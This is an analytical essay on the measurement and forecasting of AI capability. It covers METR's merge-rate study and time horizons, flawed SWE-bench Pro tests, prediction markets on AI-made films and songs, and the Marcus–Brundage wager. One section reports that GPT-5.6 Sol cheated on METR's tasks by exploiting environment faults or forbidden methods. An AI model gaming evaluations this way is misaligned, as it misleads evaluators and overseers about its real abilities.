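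METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by GPT-5 and four Anthropic models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The automatic grader had passed 265 of the changes and failed 31. METR did not tell the maintainers whether a change came from a person or a model. It asked them to review as they normally would, except that they could not run the project's usual automatic checks and were to overlook missing tests. Overlooking missing tests favoured the models, because nobody had prompted them to write any.

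On average, the merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the automatic grader's score. METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes that passed. Both findings include a correction for inconsistent reviewing. METR also gave the maintainers 47 human-written changes that the projects had originally merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% became 50%.

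Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points. The five models passed the grader on about 56% of the issues, so the maintainers would have merged changes for about 21% of the issues without the correction and a little over 30% with it. Of the changes that passed the grader, about 63% would fail review without the correction and about 43% with it.

The correction is uncertain because it depends on only 47 changes. The 68% acceptance rate has a 95% confidence interval of 54% to 80%, which would put the gap between roughly 17 and 30 points. METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the old human changes and accepted them for that reason, in which case the corrected gap is too large. METR gave each change to only one maintainer, so it could not directly measure how consistently different maintainers would judge the same change, for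 example with Cohen's kappa.

The maintainers gave three main reasons for rejecting changes that had passed the tests. Some did not properly fix the problem, some broke other code, and some were badly written or did not follow the project's conventions. Whether the last group counts as failures depends on what "success" means. A user who only wants the bug fixed might accept clumsy code, while a maintainer has to keep it working for years. A change that does not fix the problem fails by either standard, even though it passed the tests.

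The reasons for rejection also show progress that the grader could not measure. Claude Opus 4's changes were accepted only slightly more often than Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but many of its rejected changes had no problem worse than poor code quality, while more of the older model's had failed the tests. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mainly in code quality, where GPT-5 was much weaker than the Anthropic models.

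Each agent in METR's study submitted one version and never saw the maintainer's comments, while human developers usually revise their work after a review. Better prompts might also fix many of the style problems. METR therefore does not claim that the models cannot write acceptable code. The study measures how much unrevised work a maintainer would accept, which is less than the grader's score suggests, but the same models might do better with feedback.

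It is less clear whether the gap is growing. The merge rate rose more slowly than the automatic score, by 9.6 points a year, but the difference was not significant at the usual 5% level. When METR counted only models that had been the best available at their release, the difference shrank to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

A gap like this could shorten a time horizon far more than it lowers a score. Suppose that reviewers accept 60% of the work that passes, at every task length. An agent then needs to pass 83% of tasks for reviewers to accept half of all its work. In the earlier example, the agent reaches that pass rate on tasks of about 19 minutes, so its two-hour horizon shrinks by a factor of more than six. If reviewers accept less than half of the passing work, the agent has no 50% horizon. The real acceptance rate probably varies with task length, and the merge study did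 not test METR's horizon tasks, so these figures only show how sensitive the horizon is to the acceptance rate.

### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

In June 2026, METR published results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on its horizon tasks. METR had caught the model cheating more often than any public model it had tested in the same harness. It counts a run as cheating if the model exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. The estimated horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated those runs.

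| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | – |

METR's usual rule is to count cheating as failure. This makes sense for someone who wants the task done as instructed, but it may understate the model's ability, since a model that cheats might have been able to solve the task honestly. Leaving out the runs in which the model cheated avoids guessing, but it removed all the data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. The upper end of the resulting interval is more than five years of full-time work. Counting cheating as success measures how well the model can obtain a pass by any means.

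METR considers none of the three figures a robust measurement. The highest is far beyond the range its tasks can measure. The lowest depends on how much of the cheating METR detected, and METR believes the wording of prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR still judged that Sol was not far ahead of the best existing models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores from OpenAI. OpenAI had to approve the post under a confidentiality agreement, although METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

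### Tests that reject correct work

Automatic graders also fail some correct solutions. In 2026, OpenAI audited SWE-bench Verified, concluded that faulty design and contamination had made its scores uninformative, and recommended the newer SWE-bench Pro instead. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports a later audit of SWE-bench Pro and withdraws the recommendation.

The best models' pass rate on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, but OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly faulty, and OpenAI reviewed these in two ways. In one review, AI agents investigated each task and a researcher made the final decision, which identified 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers examined each task and found 249 broken, or 34.1%.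 Neither review covered the other 445 tasks, so the true share could be higher.

Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, so they rejected working code. Other tests checked too little and passed incomplete work. Some instructions left out a requirement or misled the model. These faults can raise or lower a score, so adding a fixed number of points cannot correct it. A model that scores 80.3% fails only 144 tasks, so it must have passed at least 56 of the 200 classed as broken in the agent-assisted review. Weak tests may explain some of those passes, and in other cases the model may have guessed or remembered a requirement missing from the instructions.

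OpenAI found similar faults in SWE-bench Verified. They matter for the merge study because METR assumed that maintainers would reject every change that failed the grader. If the grader often failed good work, the true gap would be smaller. METR checked the 31 failed changes, which covered 27 issues, and found a valid change wrongly rejected on only one issue. If the same share held for all the changes that failed, the gap would shrink by about 2.4 points. But the check was small and covered only three projects, so it can't rule out a larger problem elsewhere in the benchmark.

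### Forecasts that resolve on these numbers

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of AI experts, skilled forecasters known as superforecasters, and members of the public to predict the longest 80% horizon any model would reach by the end of 2026. The survey ran from April 20 to May 11, and the record was 1.5 hours when it opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public.

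On May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model. That was above the public's median forecast for the whole year and within half an hour of the other two medians. The result is evidence that the panel had underestimated the pace of progress, but the survey question is about the longest horizon, and the highest of several noisy estimates is more likely than the others to be too high.

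The treatment of cheating could matter even more. If Sol's 80% horizon were a fifth of its 50% horizon, it would be about 2.3, 14 or 54 hours, depending on the treatment. The lowest figure is below all three medians. The other two exceed them and also pass eight hours, which the median expert expected by 2030 and the median superforecaster by 2028. The ratio of one fifth is only a rule of thumb, and it would probably change with the treatment too. Even so, the same runs could suggest that the panel was either slightly optimistic or several years too cautious.

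A forecast of the 50% horizon has the same problem. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* gave a median of 24 hours for the best result by the end of 2026, with a 20th percentile of about 15 hours and an 80th percentile of about 40. If Sol's result were used to score the forecast, it would fall below that range with cheating counted as failure and above it under either of the other rules.

Question writers usually leave these choices to METR. Manifold's *Best METR 50% Time Horizon in 2026* resolves to the longest horizon "as measured by METR" and offers 18 thresholds, from more than 6 hours to more than 50. Sol passes three of them if its horizon is 11.3 hours and all 18 if it is 71 hours. The rules are brief and don't cover estimates that METR does not trust. Thirteen of the thresholds require a measurement above 16 hours, the range METR called unreliable in May.

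Manifold's *Will an AI model reach a 3 hour time horizon* is a market on whether a model will do so at 80% reliability during 2026, and it follows Metaculus's resolution. Traders put the probability at 86% in April, before Mythos Preview's result exceeded three hours by six minutes. One trader preferred to bet that the question would be annulled, reasoning that METR's existing tasks would soon be too easy to give a time horizon at 50% reliability and that METR might stop measuring.

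In January 2026, METR added longer tasks to its set and removed some flawed ones. *METR Time Horizons* reports that time horizons on the new set were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published another update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, on November 20. Faisal (2026), citing The Information, says in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

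Such changes let METR measure stronger models, but they can also change what a forecast is about. Manifold's *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* allows a new task set if it is "a clear successor with comparable difficulty" at the same task length. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the November update added more open-ended tasks as well as longer ones. Whoever resolves the question may therefore have to decide whether the difficulty is still comparable.

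### Longer tasks and real work

Someone who already knows the job would need less than a week to finish a task that METR rates at one working week. METR times skilled people who are new to the project, like a freelancer or a recent hire. When Kwa and colleagues tested some of METR's own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes an insider three hours could therefore count as 15 hours or more on METR's scale.

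This helps explain why results from inside AI companies look much weaker. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents succeeded on 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents' 50% horizon on OpenAI's own work was therefore probably around two or three hours. That is far below a working week, but much of the difference could come from whose hours are used to measure task length.

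In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam doubts that this explains everything. From the companies' data, he estimates that the 80% horizon on real work is about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment in the agents' favour, and about nine minutes at Google. His estimates on METR's scale, extrapolated from an index of general capability, are 33 and 41 times as long, whereas he cites an expected difference of up to tenfold between generalists and specialists. METR measured 3 hours 6 minutes for Mythos Preview, about 12 and 21 times the horizons on real work. That comparison probably understates the difference, since the companies' later data should include stronger models.

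Models also look less capable when people judge their work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch AI sets for an employee. METR's November update included a task in which models designed new AI evaluations, which METR's researchers scored. The researchers found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America, relaying a report by MIT Technology Review.

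## A full film from a prompt: a threshold left to one person's judgement

Somebody has to watch a film to decide whether it is good enough, because there is no check similar to running a program. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, makes that decision for a Manifold market with more than 4,400 traders.

Alexander made forecasts for January 1, 2028, in Astral Codex Ten's *Grading My 2018 Predictions For 2023* (2023). He imagined giving an AI system $2 and a one-line request for a two-hour crossover of Star Wars and Star Trek. He gave a 40% chance that AI could make a short cartoon clip roughly matching a request, and a 2% chance that it could make a film "equal in quality to existing big-budget movies". He opened the Manifold market *In early 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full high-quality movie* at about the same time.

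The market's description is only three sentences long, and the first gives a request for the same crossover as an example prompt. The film should be "more or less comparable to a big-budget studio film", but a film that would fail a full Turing test can still count if it is "pretty good". The AI system can be private if it is "confirmed to exist". A film can be pretty good without equalling the best that studios make, so a trader who agreed with Alexander's 2% could still reasonably pay more than that for Yes.

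### What the words leave open

The market gives 120 minutes as an example of a "full" film but sets no minimum length. The deadline is also loose, because "early 2028" could include weeks or months after January 1. Alexander's other markets for 2028 have the same problem. On Manifold's *In 2028, will an AI be able to play randomly selected computer*, a trader pointed out that an AI developed in December 2028 would fit the title, but the market would resolve No.

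Traders disagree most about quality. In May 2025, one Manifold trader thought slight morphing in the background should not matter if the film stayed watchable and coherent. Another accepted that viewers might recognise the film as AI-made from details such as an overused camera shot, but thought it should otherwise seem like a real film. A large holder of No shares, commenting on Astral Codex Ten, was relying on "Scott's honest interpretation" of the wording and thought a film whose characters changed haircuts in every scene would fall far short.

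Human productions have continuity errors too. One Manifold trader mentioned the TV series *Fringe*, in which a dead character appears alive in an episode left over from an earlier season. So "comparable to a big-budget studio film" can't reasonably mean free of mistakes, and Alexander would have to decide how many to allow.

The phrase "to a prompt" leaves unclear whether a chain of models counts. Alexander sketched one in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 2/19/24* (2024). A language model would write a plot summary, expand it into a 100-point outline and turn that into 100 one-minute scenes. A video model would then generate each scene. He called this "the dumbest possible way to do this" and did not present it as a ruling, but he probably would not have suggested it if he thought chains were ineligible.

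Traders have mostly read the question the same way. When one trader asked about a film written and edited entirely by Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, another proposed a test based on human effort. Any combination of models would count if a person could make one film with 20 seconds of prompting, or 1,000 films with 20,000 seconds. Developers could spend months building such a system. But a person who ran each model separately and passed its output to the next would fail the test, because every new film would need the same work again.

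A trader on a spin-off Manifold market, *In 2028, will an AI be able to generate a full low-quality*, also said that running the tools separately would not count, citing clarifications in the main market's comments. The main market's description had no such rule in February 2025 or April 2026.

It also sets no limit on the length of the prompt. One trader asked Alexander in 2025 whether a prompt could be anything that fits in a model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), which would allow a complete screenplay. Others replied that the one-line example rules this out and that the AI should write its own script. The answer could matter a great deal, since a screenplay supplies the plot and dialogue. One reader of Alexander's blog expected a good script to be the part AI still couldn't produce by 2030.

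"Confirmed to exist" does not specify who must confirm it. A company could show one excellent film and claim that it came from a single prompt without editing. Alexander would have to decide whether to believe the company and whether one chosen film showed that the system could handle other requests. Perhaps nobody will try to make such a film. In May 2025, a trader already had a program to chain the models together, but estimated that a run would cost $3,000 in cloud credits and thought it probably wasn't worth the money.

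### Two forecasts in one price

The market's price is a forecast of both what AI will be able to do and what Alexander will accept. Traders know this, and at least one has opened a separate market on how he will resolve the question.

Suppose that there is a 50% chance that somebody will present a borderline film by the deadline, and a 40% chance that Alexander would accept it. Together these contribute 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20 to the probability of Yes. If there is also a 6% chance of a film so good that he would certainly accept it, the total is

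$$P(\text{Yes}) = 0.06 + 0.50 \times 0.40 = 0.26$$

That is also the market's price in April 2026. But a 25% chance of a borderline film and an 80% chance of acceptance would give the same 26%, so the price alone can't show how much progress traders expect from AI. Traders who agreed about AI could also disagree about the price. With the first set of numbers, someone who expected Alexander to reject every borderline film would estimate 6%, while someone who expected him to accept them all would estimate 56%. If he announced that morphing backgrounds were acceptable, the price could jump without any change in the technology.

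Traders disagree about how strictly Alexander will judge. One Manifold trader thought the biggest risk of betting on No was that he would call a film "pretty good" even if the characters' legs blended together. Another replied that he would not do that. A third recalled Alexander's 2% forecast and argued that he would not go out of his way to resolve the market Yes. That trader added that he might choose No if AI films existed but he disliked them.

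Almost anyone would reject a film in which legs merge, so his taste will probably matter more as the films improve. *Is Video AI Having Its GPT-3 Moment?* (2026), from the investment firm Activant Capital, predicts that video models will become equally realistic but keep different creative styles, much as Spielberg and Nolan do. If so, later disputes will be less about visible defects and more about whether a film is good.

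The price can also move for reasons unrelated to either forecast. It fell sharply in early 2024, and a reader of Alexander's blog attributed the drop to one trader leaving Manifold and selling all their shares.

### From 40% to 26%, and partway back

OpenAI's announcement of its video model Sora in February 2024 raised the price from about 30% to about 40%. It was again 40% in February 2025 and 38% on May 24, shortly after Google released Veo 3, a video model that also generates sound. By April 18, 2026, the price had dropped to 26%. It had risen to 32% by June 10, according to Accrue's *Manifold Creator*.

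In March 2026, between the last two Manifold prices, OpenAI decided to close the Sora app and its other video products. Some traders saw this as evidence that the company did not expect to solve long video soon. Others blamed high running costs and pointed out that OpenAI had not announced an end to its research on video models. The closure casts more doubt on whether OpenAI will make the film than on whether anyone can.

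In mid-2026, video models still produced clips of roughly 8 to 20 seconds, according to FutureSearch (2026), a company that builds AI forecasting systems. Because films are made up of short shots, clip length is less of an obstacle than keeping the characters, voices and plot consistent from one shot to the next. People had already used AI to make longer films, including the 95-minute *Hell Grind* and the 75-minute *Dreams of Violets*, but they generated thousands of clips and edited them heavily. Reviewers still complained of nonsensical plots, jitter and awkward dialogue.

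In July 2026, the maker of a small YouTube channel tried to produce a feature-length film while leaving as much of the work as possible to AI. *Can an LLM make a feature length movie on its own* describes the result, an adaptation of William Hope Hodgson's novel *The House on the Borderland*. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 coordinated eleven other models, which produced the images, video, narration and music. Fable's first storyboard ran only 49 minutes, and it repeatedly put too much action into eight-second shots. The final cut lasted almost 108 minutes and used 849 of the 6,358 clips generated. All that footage would have cost about $5,146 at the price of one of the better video models.

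This film was long enough for Alexander's market but failed on two other counts. It did not come from a single prompt, because the maker watched successive cuts, typically wrote about 400 lines of corrections after each, and asked the models to make them. The maker also judged it a failure by the standards of films in general, and one viewer said there was almost no continuity between shots. The maker still expects all these problems to be fixed by the end of 2027, just before the market's deadline.

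Shorter films had won more praise. The State of AI Report, which covers events up to late September 2026, had predicted that a film or short made with significant use of AI would win major audience praise and provoke a backlash. It graded this prediction "Partial" and cited a short film.

### Replacing his judgement with rules

Other question writers have tried to leave less to one person's judgement. A stricter Manifold question is about the release of the first feature film made completely by AI. FutureSearch reworded Alexander's question for its own forecast. Another Manifold question, *In which year will an AI-generated movie become the first major box office success*, uses ticket sales as a proxy for quality.

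| Version | Minimum length | Human contribution | Test of quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alexander | Not specified | A prompt of unspecified length | Alexander's judgement |
| Stricter Manifold question | 90 minutes | A prompt of up to 2,048 characters and no editing | As good as a 2022 Hollywood film that cost over $100 million |
| FutureSearch | 90 minutes | A text prompt | Broadly comparable to a big-budget studio film |
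| Box office | 60 minutes | Up to 1% of the script and core creative content, and 5% of the images | $100 million in ticket sales within 12 months |

The stricter Manifold question settles several disputes about Alexander's wording. It limits the prompt to 2,048 characters, which is too short for a screenplay, and bars people from joining the scenes together or choosing the best version of a shot. They may still show several finished films to focus groups before releasing one, so some human selection remains possible. The film must also appear in cinemas or on a paid service, whereas Alexander would accept a private system.

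If people dispute the film's quality, a majority of 100 randomly surveyed people can decide. This replaces one person's taste with the public's, but a close result would depend partly on chance. If 55% of the public thought the film was good enough, about 18% of such surveys would still fail to find a majority. The question's list of expensive films for comparison is also very mixed. It includes both *Top Gun: Maverick* and *Moonfall*, and a viewer could easily think an AI film better than one and worse than the other.

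FutureSearch's version has a deadline of January 1, 2028, and a credible demonstration, a research paper or an announcement by a major laboratory or studio could confirm that the system exists. It still doesn't name anyone to judge the film. FutureSearch considered success highly improbable, partly because it expected the film to need "zero-defect continuity". That standard is much higher than "pretty good", and many studio films would not meet it.

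Anyone can check ticket sales, but sales also depend on marketing and curiosity. A mediocre film could attract crowds because it is the first of its kind, and an excellent one might go straight to a streaming service. In February 2026, the market gave about even odds that a film would succeed by the end of 2035, though only four people had traded.

The low-quality spin-off keeps a single judge but gives traders a more concrete standard. Its creator compares the AI film with *The Room*, a famously bad film, and requires that it have a minimally coherent plot and not be too painful to watch. The price was 68% in September 2024, almost twice the main market's. *AI and Its Consequences* goes further by requiring the AI to write only the script.

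### When the chart is clear but "AI-created" is not

For a song, chart position is a much clearer test of success. In August 2026, 911 forecasters on Metaculus' *Will an AI-created song chart in the top 20 of the Billboard* gave a 26% chance that an AI-created song would reach the top 20 of the Hot 100, the main US singles chart, before 2027.

The question was part of a forecasting contest that Alexander's blog runs with Metaculus. One Astral Codex Ten reader, going by the headline alone, gave estimates from 5% to 80% depending on how the judges would define an AI-created song. For example, a person might write a song for an AI voice, edit AI-written lyrics and then compose and sing the music, or generate thousands of instrumental loops and use two as backing tracks. Another reader replied that the full criteria were on Metaculus. Still, the range of estimates shows how much a forecast can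 depend on who counts as the song's creator, even when nobody disputes the chart.

Two Manifold markets set very different thresholds for an AI-generated song. Manifold's *AI-generated song in Billboard Top 100 by end of 2025?* counted a song if AI had generated or "significantly assisted" at least half of the audio content. Manifold's *Will a fully AI-generated song reach Billboard Top 10 by 2027?* excludes any human singing, songwriting or production, and leaves ambiguous cases to its creator. The stricter market's rules set a deadline of December 31, 2026, which conflicts with its inclusion of answers in 2027. Traders had put 68% of the probability on those answers.

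The chart's publisher can also affect the outcome. Metaculus users cited a report that Billboard had blocked an AI song from the Hot 100 as a reason for a lower forecast. If Billboard excludes a song that would otherwise have qualified, the song's absence from the chart is weak evidence of how well AI can make popular music.

### A threshold set by one person's own use

The AI researcher Jacob Pfau created a Manifold market about his own needs, titled *When will there be an AGI for most tasks I care about?* It listed ten tasks, including writing code, reviewing research, acting as a therapist and making podcasts from academic papers. The market would resolve when he got a single AI to do at least six of them. He would put little effort into prompting, because he wanted to know when the tasks would be easy.

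Some of the criteria were numerical, such as the requirement that he accept 90% of the AI's reworded flashcards. Others depended entirely on him, such as whether he would willingly read an AI-written story to the end. He also allowed himself to count a task as achieved if a model was very useful for it but did not meet every detail of the criteria.

On November 11, 2025, Pfau decided that AI had reached the threshold that year. He had used it for creative writing, music recommendations, exercise advice and turning notes into text. He also suspected that a new peer-review service was often better than a random student from the same department. These examples cover about four of the ten tasks. He described the others as "variously fulfilled", but thought podcasts were not yet good enough and help with his writing was borderline. The peer-review service was separate, so it isn't clear that one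 individual AI did six of the tasks.

This makes the ruling hard for an outsider to check, although Pfau had offered to publish the relevant AI conversations on request. But nobody was better placed than Pfau to decide which tools he found useful. Alexander has no such knowledge of whether a film is comparable to a studio production, so his market depends more on others trusting his taste.

### Trusting a single resolver

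A single resolver can follow the purpose of a question when its wording fails, and so avoid a mismatch between headline and rules like the one in Polymarket's Olympiad question. Alexander could reject a film that met every written rule but was unwatchable, and he does not need to anticipate every way of combining models. Traders can study what he has written and ask him questions, and a public ruling that looked dishonest would damage his reputation. His low initial forecast would also make a Yes ruling from him more convincing.

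But an honest person can still have unusual taste. With only one rater, nobody can measure inter-rater agreement, and the verdict could change with the film he happened to watch or the standards of the day. Traders also have to spend time predicting his judgement. One who had bet heavily on his markets wrote that it was more fun to bet on the event than "on nuances of a creator's intention". The problem is more serious for someone who wants to use the price to plan for advances in AI, because they can't separate the traders' forecast of AI progress from their forecast of his verdict.

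Some safeguards are easy to adopt. Pfau kept his own stake below 50 units of play money at all times. The creator of Manifold's *In 2030, which of the following prompts will an AI be able*, a market inspired by Alexander's, does not bet on it. That market also lists specific prompts and sets a rough price limit of $100 per film, so traders know more about what the creator will test. *Long list of AI questions* would leave many of its questions to a "resolution council", which could reduce the effect of one person's taste if its members were willing to do the work.

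A council would also help if the resolver left. The creator of the AGI markets described earlier deleted their account, and in November 2025 a moderator added instructions to one of them, Manifold's *Will we get AGI before 2028*. It will resolve No if a separate market on the year of AGI resolves No for 2027 and every earlier year. If the separate market resolves Yes for any of those years, the moderators will still have to examine the details.

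## Pulitzer and Oscar calibre: the Marcus–Brundage wager

On December 30, 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage made a bet that also depends on whether creative work is good enough, but they left that decision to a panel of judges. Marcus is a psychologist and a prominent sceptic of generative AI. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had left OpenAI two months earlier, expects much faster progress than Marcus does.

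In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage list ten tasks. If AI can perform at least eight of them by the end of 2027, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity of Brundage's choice. Otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice. Both have promised to donate their stakes whoever wins, so the winner in effect chooses where all $22,000 goes.

Someone who bet real money on Brundage's terms would need about a 91% chance of winning to break even. Marcus and Brundage say the odds reflect Brundage's confidence and warn readers not to infer Marcus's beliefs from them. In *2025 in AI predictions*, Taylor quotes Brundage's rough forecast of "something pretty clearly superhuman in most respects" by the end of 2027.

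### The challenge to Elon Musk

Marcus had already proposed most of the tasks in challenges to Elon Musk. In 2022, Musk said he expected AGI by 2029, and Marcus offered to bet $100,000 against it. *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider* set out five tests: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and translate mathematical proofs into a form a computer can check. Musk would win if AI passed three. Other people matched the offer, raising it to $500,000, but Musk had not replied a week later. Marcus (2022) called the conditions "very specific" in *Fortune*. In June 2024, he added that a single system had to pass the three tests.

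The prize criteria came from a later dispute over Musk's 2024 prediction that AI would be smarter than any one human by around the end of 2025. Marcus (2024), in *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, offered to bet $1 million against this, and Damion Hankejh raised the offer to $10 million. Marcus listed eleven things that ordinary people do, such as babysitting and driving in a new place. He then added three that some of the most skilled people manage "at least occasionally": writing Pulitzer-calibre books, writing Oscar-calibre screenplays, and making "paradigm-shifting, Nobel-caliber scientific discoveries".

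In that challenge, Marcus needed only one piece of intellectual work that the best humans could do and AI could not. He could use a vague, very high standard because nobody would have to decide exactly where it lay. The wager with Brundage turned the same three phrases into tests that AI has to pass, so the judges may have to decide the minimum quality that counts as "Oscar-calibre".

The three phrases were originally meant to test whether AI surpassed the best humans, but Marcus and Brundage agree that success on eight tasks would be strong evidence that it had become general. One of their readers objected that very few people could do what any of the three phrases describes, so a system that could would be well beyond AGI.

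Musk accepted neither of the later offers. On August 31, 2026, he predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027, also the wager's deadline. Marcus (2026) points out in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* that this was much the same prediction with a later date.

### The ten tasks

Marcus and Brundage left out physical tasks such as cooking, partly so that the outcome would not depend on advances in robotics. The table starts with the tasks that are easiest to check.

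| Task | What judges can check | What they must decide |
|---|---|---|
| Translate published proofs into computer-checkable form | Whether a proof checker accepts them | Whether each translated theorem matches the original |
| Answer questions about a new novel | Events and characters | Motives and meaning beyond the literal text |
| Follow a new film, know when to laugh and summarise it without spoilers | Invented events and revealed twists | Humour and ambiguous scenes |
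| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it | Progress and time taken | Which games to use and what their "basics" are |
| Write legal briefs | Whether the cited cases exist | Whether the argument is cogent and persuasive |
| Write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code for a non-expert | Length and test results | How hard the program should be |
| Write short biographies and obituaries | Facts and length | Whether they are engaging and well written |
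| Make a Nobel-calibre discovery | Whether the result holds up | Whether it shifts a paradigm |
| Write Pulitzer-calibre fiction and non-fiction books | Factual accuracy of the non-fiction | Literary quality |
| Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | Format and length | Dramatic quality |

The AI must do the last three tasks with "little or no human involvement".

Even the easier tasks are open to dispute. One reader pointed out that a compiler is much harder to write than a copy of a blogging site, and 10,000 lines of one programming language can express far more than 10,000 lines of another. Another asked about the film *No Country for Old Men*, whose viewers still argue about whether the killer murders a particular character. Marcus replied that it would be a great answer to say "hard to say" and give considerations on both sides. A third reader said that a detail in the scene settles the question,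 and that an AI that missed it was certainly not AGI.

The tasks also differ in how often the AI has to succeed. It must answer questions about novels and write code "reliably", but the legal brief task doesn't include that word. A reader complained that this left the bet open to cherry-picking, since a single brief without invented cases could be a fluke.

Seven of the tasks don't mention a prize. If AI succeeds at all seven, Brundage still needs the judges to accept one of the three prize-calibre tasks. If it fails at one of the seven, he needs two, and if it fails at two, he needs all three. If each of the seven tasks has a 90% chance of success, each of the other three has a 20% chance, and the results are independent, Brundage has about a 27% chance of winning. If a more lenient panel raised the chance for each prize-calibre task to 50%, his chance would rise to about 62% with no change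 in the technology. Independence is a simplification, because judges who are lenient about novels will probably be lenient about screenplays too.

### Changes to two tasks

Marcus and Brundage later amended the task about biographies and obituaries to require that both match the "length and quality" of obituaries in the *New York Times*. This gives the judges a known length and many human examples for comparison. But it also restricts the task to one newspaper's form and adds another standard of quality, although a milder one than a Pulitzer Prize. In 2024, Marcus had listed engaging obituaries among the things that ordinary people do, but most ordinary people could not write one for the *New York Times*.

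The mathematics task originally called for "arbitrary" proofs from the literature. Daniel Litt, a mathematician in Toronto, raised concerns about its structure and discussed them with Ernest Davis, who first framed the task. A research proof may rely on hundreds of pages of earlier work, and a system might have to translate all of it before reaching the proof itself. In the revised test, the AI must succeed on all 20 papers, which come from different areas of mathematics. The proofs may cite only results already in libraries of computer-checkable mathematics, or results the AI can trace back to those libraries by reading a limited number of extra pages.

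The new test has a definite end but is still demanding, since a system that handles 95% of such papers would pass only about 36% of the time. The test leaves out proofs that depend on large bodies of untranslated work, so a pass would be weaker evidence about mathematics as a whole. The choice of papers also depends on the limit on extra reading, which the amendment gives only as "N [TBA]". A high limit would restore some of the difficulty that Litt's objection removed.

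### What the judges may assume

The judges have "broad discretion". They can consult anyone and take months to decide. They are also supposed to consider whether a task is technically feasible at a modest cost, with about $1 million of computing and 10 person-weeks of effort per task as a guide. AI can therefore get credit for a task nobody has attempted, for example because the task has no commercial value. This avoids a problem in the Metaculus question, where the lack of a Montezuma's Revenge test could delay the whole result.

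But it also means the judges may have to estimate what a system would have done. For the mathematics task, they could run the test if somebody paid for it. They would find it much harder to decide whether an untried system could have written a prize-worthy novel, since even its developers wouldn't know until they had read one.

The allowance of 10 person-weeks is also hard to reconcile with "little or no human involvement". Developers could presumably use the time to prepare the system, but it is less clear whether they could use the time to choose among drafts. At two hours per script and 40 hours a week, someone could read about 200 screenplays in 10 weeks and submit the best. The AI would have written every word, but the result would also depend on the reader's taste.

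Marcus and Brundage allow some tailoring to individual tasks, because people also study films before they write good screenplays. But the ten tasks should not need "10 completely separate systems", and a system built entirely for one task would not qualify. The judges decide how general a system has to be, so they may face the same arguments as the people who resolve the Metaculus questions about "unified" AI.

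### What counts as prize calibre

In *Something's Coming*, the screenwriter John August (2025) considered the wager's screenplay task as a member of the Academy, whose members vote for the Oscars. He wrote that he could not give "precise delimiters" between an Oscar-calibre screenplay and one that is "pretty good". He thought the writing should feel original, compelling and emotionally honest in each scene and across 120 pages. August was sceptical that AI would manage this by the end of 2027, but admitted that his doubts might come partly from ego or a wish to move the goalposts.

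Alexander requires only that a film in his market be "pretty good". The judges of the wager, however, may have to make the distinction that August could not define. They would also be reading an unfilmed script, whereas Academy voters normally judge the writing of a finished film.

One reader of the wager suggested a blind test for books and screenplays. Judges would receive works they had not read and try to identify which were written by AI. An AI's work would pass if the judges grouped it with the human prizewinners, but the result would depend heavily on who the judges were.

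In *AI-generated poetry is indistinguishable from human-written poetry and is rated more favorably*, Porter and Machery (2024) ran a similar test on people without expertise in poetry. They used ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, to imitate ten well-known poets, including Shakespeare and T. S. Eliot. Each of 1,634 participants read five poems by one of the poets and five imitations, and guessed whether a human or an AI had written each. They were right 46.6% of the time, slightly below chance, because they attributed the AI's poems to a human more often than the poets' own.

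In a second experiment, 696 people rated poems for qualities such as rhythm and beauty, and tended to score the AI's poems higher. Porter and Machery suggest that these poems were simpler and easier to understand, and that readers mistook the complexity of the human poems for machine-made incoherence. If lay readers' preferences defined prize calibre, a model from 2022 would already have reached it in poetry, which few literary judges would accept.

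*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books over Expert Human Writers* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared expert and lay readers. AI models and graduates of creative-writing programmes each wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of one of 50 award-winning authors. Then 159 readers, some with similar training and others without, chose between a human and an AI passage without knowing which was which.

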